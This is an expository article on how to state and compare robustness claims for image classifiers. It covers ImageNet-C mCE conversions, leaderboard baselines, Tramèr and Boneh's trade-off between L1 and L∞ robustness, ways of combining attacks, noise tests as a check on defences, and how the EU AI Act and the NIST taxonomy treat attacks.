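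Average error on ImageNet-C can be roughly converted to mCE by dividing it by AlexNet's average error, which is 78.88%. The ordinary ResNet-50 has an average error of 60.52%, which converts to 76.7%, the same as its published mCE. By this method, an mCE of 53.6% corresponds to an average error of about 42%, and the 67.55% accuracy in the fourth row corresponds to an mCE of about 41%.

Much of the remaining gap between these two ImageNet-C leaders may come from the leaderboards' rules. Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard is limited to ResNet-50s trained on the standard ImageNet collection, while the RobustBench leader is a vision transformer. A third list, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, allows any model design and any training data. Its top entry is a DINO v2 model from 2023 with an mCE of 28.2%, or roughly 22% average error.

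A robustness claim must also state its baseline. One method on Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard has an mCE of 74.3%, only 2.4 points better than the listed ResNet-50. But the method's own baseline was a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6%, so the improvement was 6.3 points.

The 8-point gap between the two ImageNet rows for RobustBench (59.68% accuracy under attack and 67.55% under corruption) is meaningless, because the scores belong to different networks and nobody matched the severity of the corruptions to the attack budget. A larger budget would lower the first figure, and milder corruptions would raise the second. An ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 39.48% accuracy under corruption and none under attack, which shows how different the tests are.

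Small differences within a single leaderboard can also mean little. The top two networks on ImageNet under attack score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 that Croce and colleagues use in their ImageNet example.

### Different attacks require different defences

A claim of adversarial robustness must name the norm that limits the perturbation, because the word "adversarial" doesn't specify one. Besides L2 and L∞, researchers often use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. An L1 limit favours large changes to a few pixels, whereas an L∞ limit allows only small changes, but to every pixel. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resisting one of these two kinds of perturbation can require being vulnerable to the other.

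Their proof uses artificial data with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input contains one strong value, which usually equals the label, and many weak values, which are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label. Suppose the strong value is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 independent weak values, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak values then has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

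| Classifier | No attack | L∞ budget of 0.04 | L1 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong value | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Uses only the sum of the weak values | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L∞ attack shifts every weak value by 0.04, which moves their sum by 400 and reverses its usual sign. It can't reverse the strong value, which would have to move by 2. The L1 attack can change the values by a total of only 2, which is enough to reverse the strong value but not the sum of the weak ones.

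The conflict remains even if a classifier combines both kinds of evidence. Suppose the L∞ attack reverses the weak values of inputs from class +1, and the L1 attack reverses the strong value of inputs from class −1. In both cases, the strong value then points to +1 and the weak values point to −1. The two sets of inputs are statistically identical but have opposite labels, so any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

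Photographs are far more complicated than this, and the theorem doesn't prove that the same choice is necessary for them. Tramèr and Boneh therefore also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using whichever type of perturbation did the most harm on each image. The error rates of these networks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks trained against each type separately.

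Results were worse on MNIST, where a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together seemed to resist all three, but was only 52% accurate once the tests included attacks that do not use gradients. Training had masked the network's gradients against L1 and L2 attacks. Adversarial training can thus give the same false appearance of robustness as a badly tested defence.

### Averages over several attacks

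A claim about several attack types must also state how it combines their results. Suppose an L∞ attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images and an L1 attack fools it on 50 of the other 60. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 50% under the second, so the average is 55% and the minimum is 50%. But an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image succeeds on 90 of them, leaving accuracy at 10%. Tramèr and Boneh consider this last measure the most natural for security.

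An attacker may also combine types of perturbation in one image, for example by rotating it slightly and then adding a small L∞ perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a linear classifier, splitting the attack proportionally between two norms, such as using half of each budget, gives the attacker no advantage over using only the more effective norm. But combining L∞ changes with rotations and shifts can do more harm than either alone.

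*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, April 2026) reports a test of ten RobustBench networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. Accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under L∞ attacks alone, and accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. L1 attacks reduced accuracy the most. Talluri describes the worst case as the minimum over norms, which seems to mean the lowest of the separate accuracies. If so, an attacker who chose the norm separately for each image could reduce accuracy further.

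The direction of this result is believable, since it agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's, but the figures are hard to interpret. Talluri lists five L∞ budgets, five L2 budgets and four L1 budgets but doesn't state which ones the reported drops refer to, and larger L1 budgets would produce a larger drop. The abstract also gives the gap between the average and the worst case as 23.5 points, while the results section gives it as 11.2. Three of the ten networks have names that don't match their RobustBench scores, so it is unclear which networks Talluri tested.

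Testing each type of attack at only one budget can also mislead. Kang and colleagues tested five types at six or seven budgets each, for a total of 32 attacks. Training against large elastic distortions, which shift pixels smoothly, generally improved accuracy on them but reduced accuracy under every other type of attack. A test at a single small budget would have missed this. When they deliberately chose unequal ranges of budgets, L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

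### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues advise researchers to test adversarial defences on common corruptions as well as on attacks. To support this advice, they tested several published ImageNet defences, all of which other researchers had already broken, on images with Gaussian noise. The defences included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, removing noise with a trained network, and randomly resizing and padding the image. None improved accuracy on the noisy images. Because a noise test requires no attack, the inventors could have used one to spot a problem before publication.

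The evidence is one-sided, though, because Ford and colleagues chose defences they already knew had failed. It shows that the check would have caught these defences, but not how often it would wrongly reject one that works. For example, the check would reject Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, even though that network resists small L∞ perturbations.

Passing the check proves even less, since Laugros and colleagues' network trained on ten distortions did well in noise and still failed under attack.

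A noise test precise enough to replace an attack would also need far too many samples. RobustBench uses an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. For an image whose nearest error is that far away, the half-space formula predicts about one error in 3.5 million noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Accuracy in noise is still useful as a warning sign and as a result in its own right.

### The distinction in law and standards

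Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, also separates accidents from attacks. One part requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Another deals with people who try to exploit a system's weaknesses, and names adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. Camera sensor noise and routine compression artefacts would normally fall under the first part, and adversarial perturbations under the second.

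The legal distinction depends on whether someone is trying to interfere with the system, while the technical one depends on whether the perturbation depends on the classifier. These can differ because an attacker may use a distortion that takes no account of the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention a 2017 study that defeated Google's image-recognition service with impulse noise, one of their common corruptions. Under Article 15, deliberately adding such noise could count as an attack, although a benchmark would measure it as an average-case distortion.

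The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives testers standard terms for some of the details in a robustness claim. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers only attacks, so it excludes accidental noise and routine compression.

According to Talluri, neither Article 15 nor the NIST taxonomy prescribes a procedure for evaluating robustness. The same network could therefore look safe in one company's assessment and vulnerable in another's if the first company used a weak attack or a small budget. Anyone comparing the two assessments would need to know the norm, budget and attack used in each.
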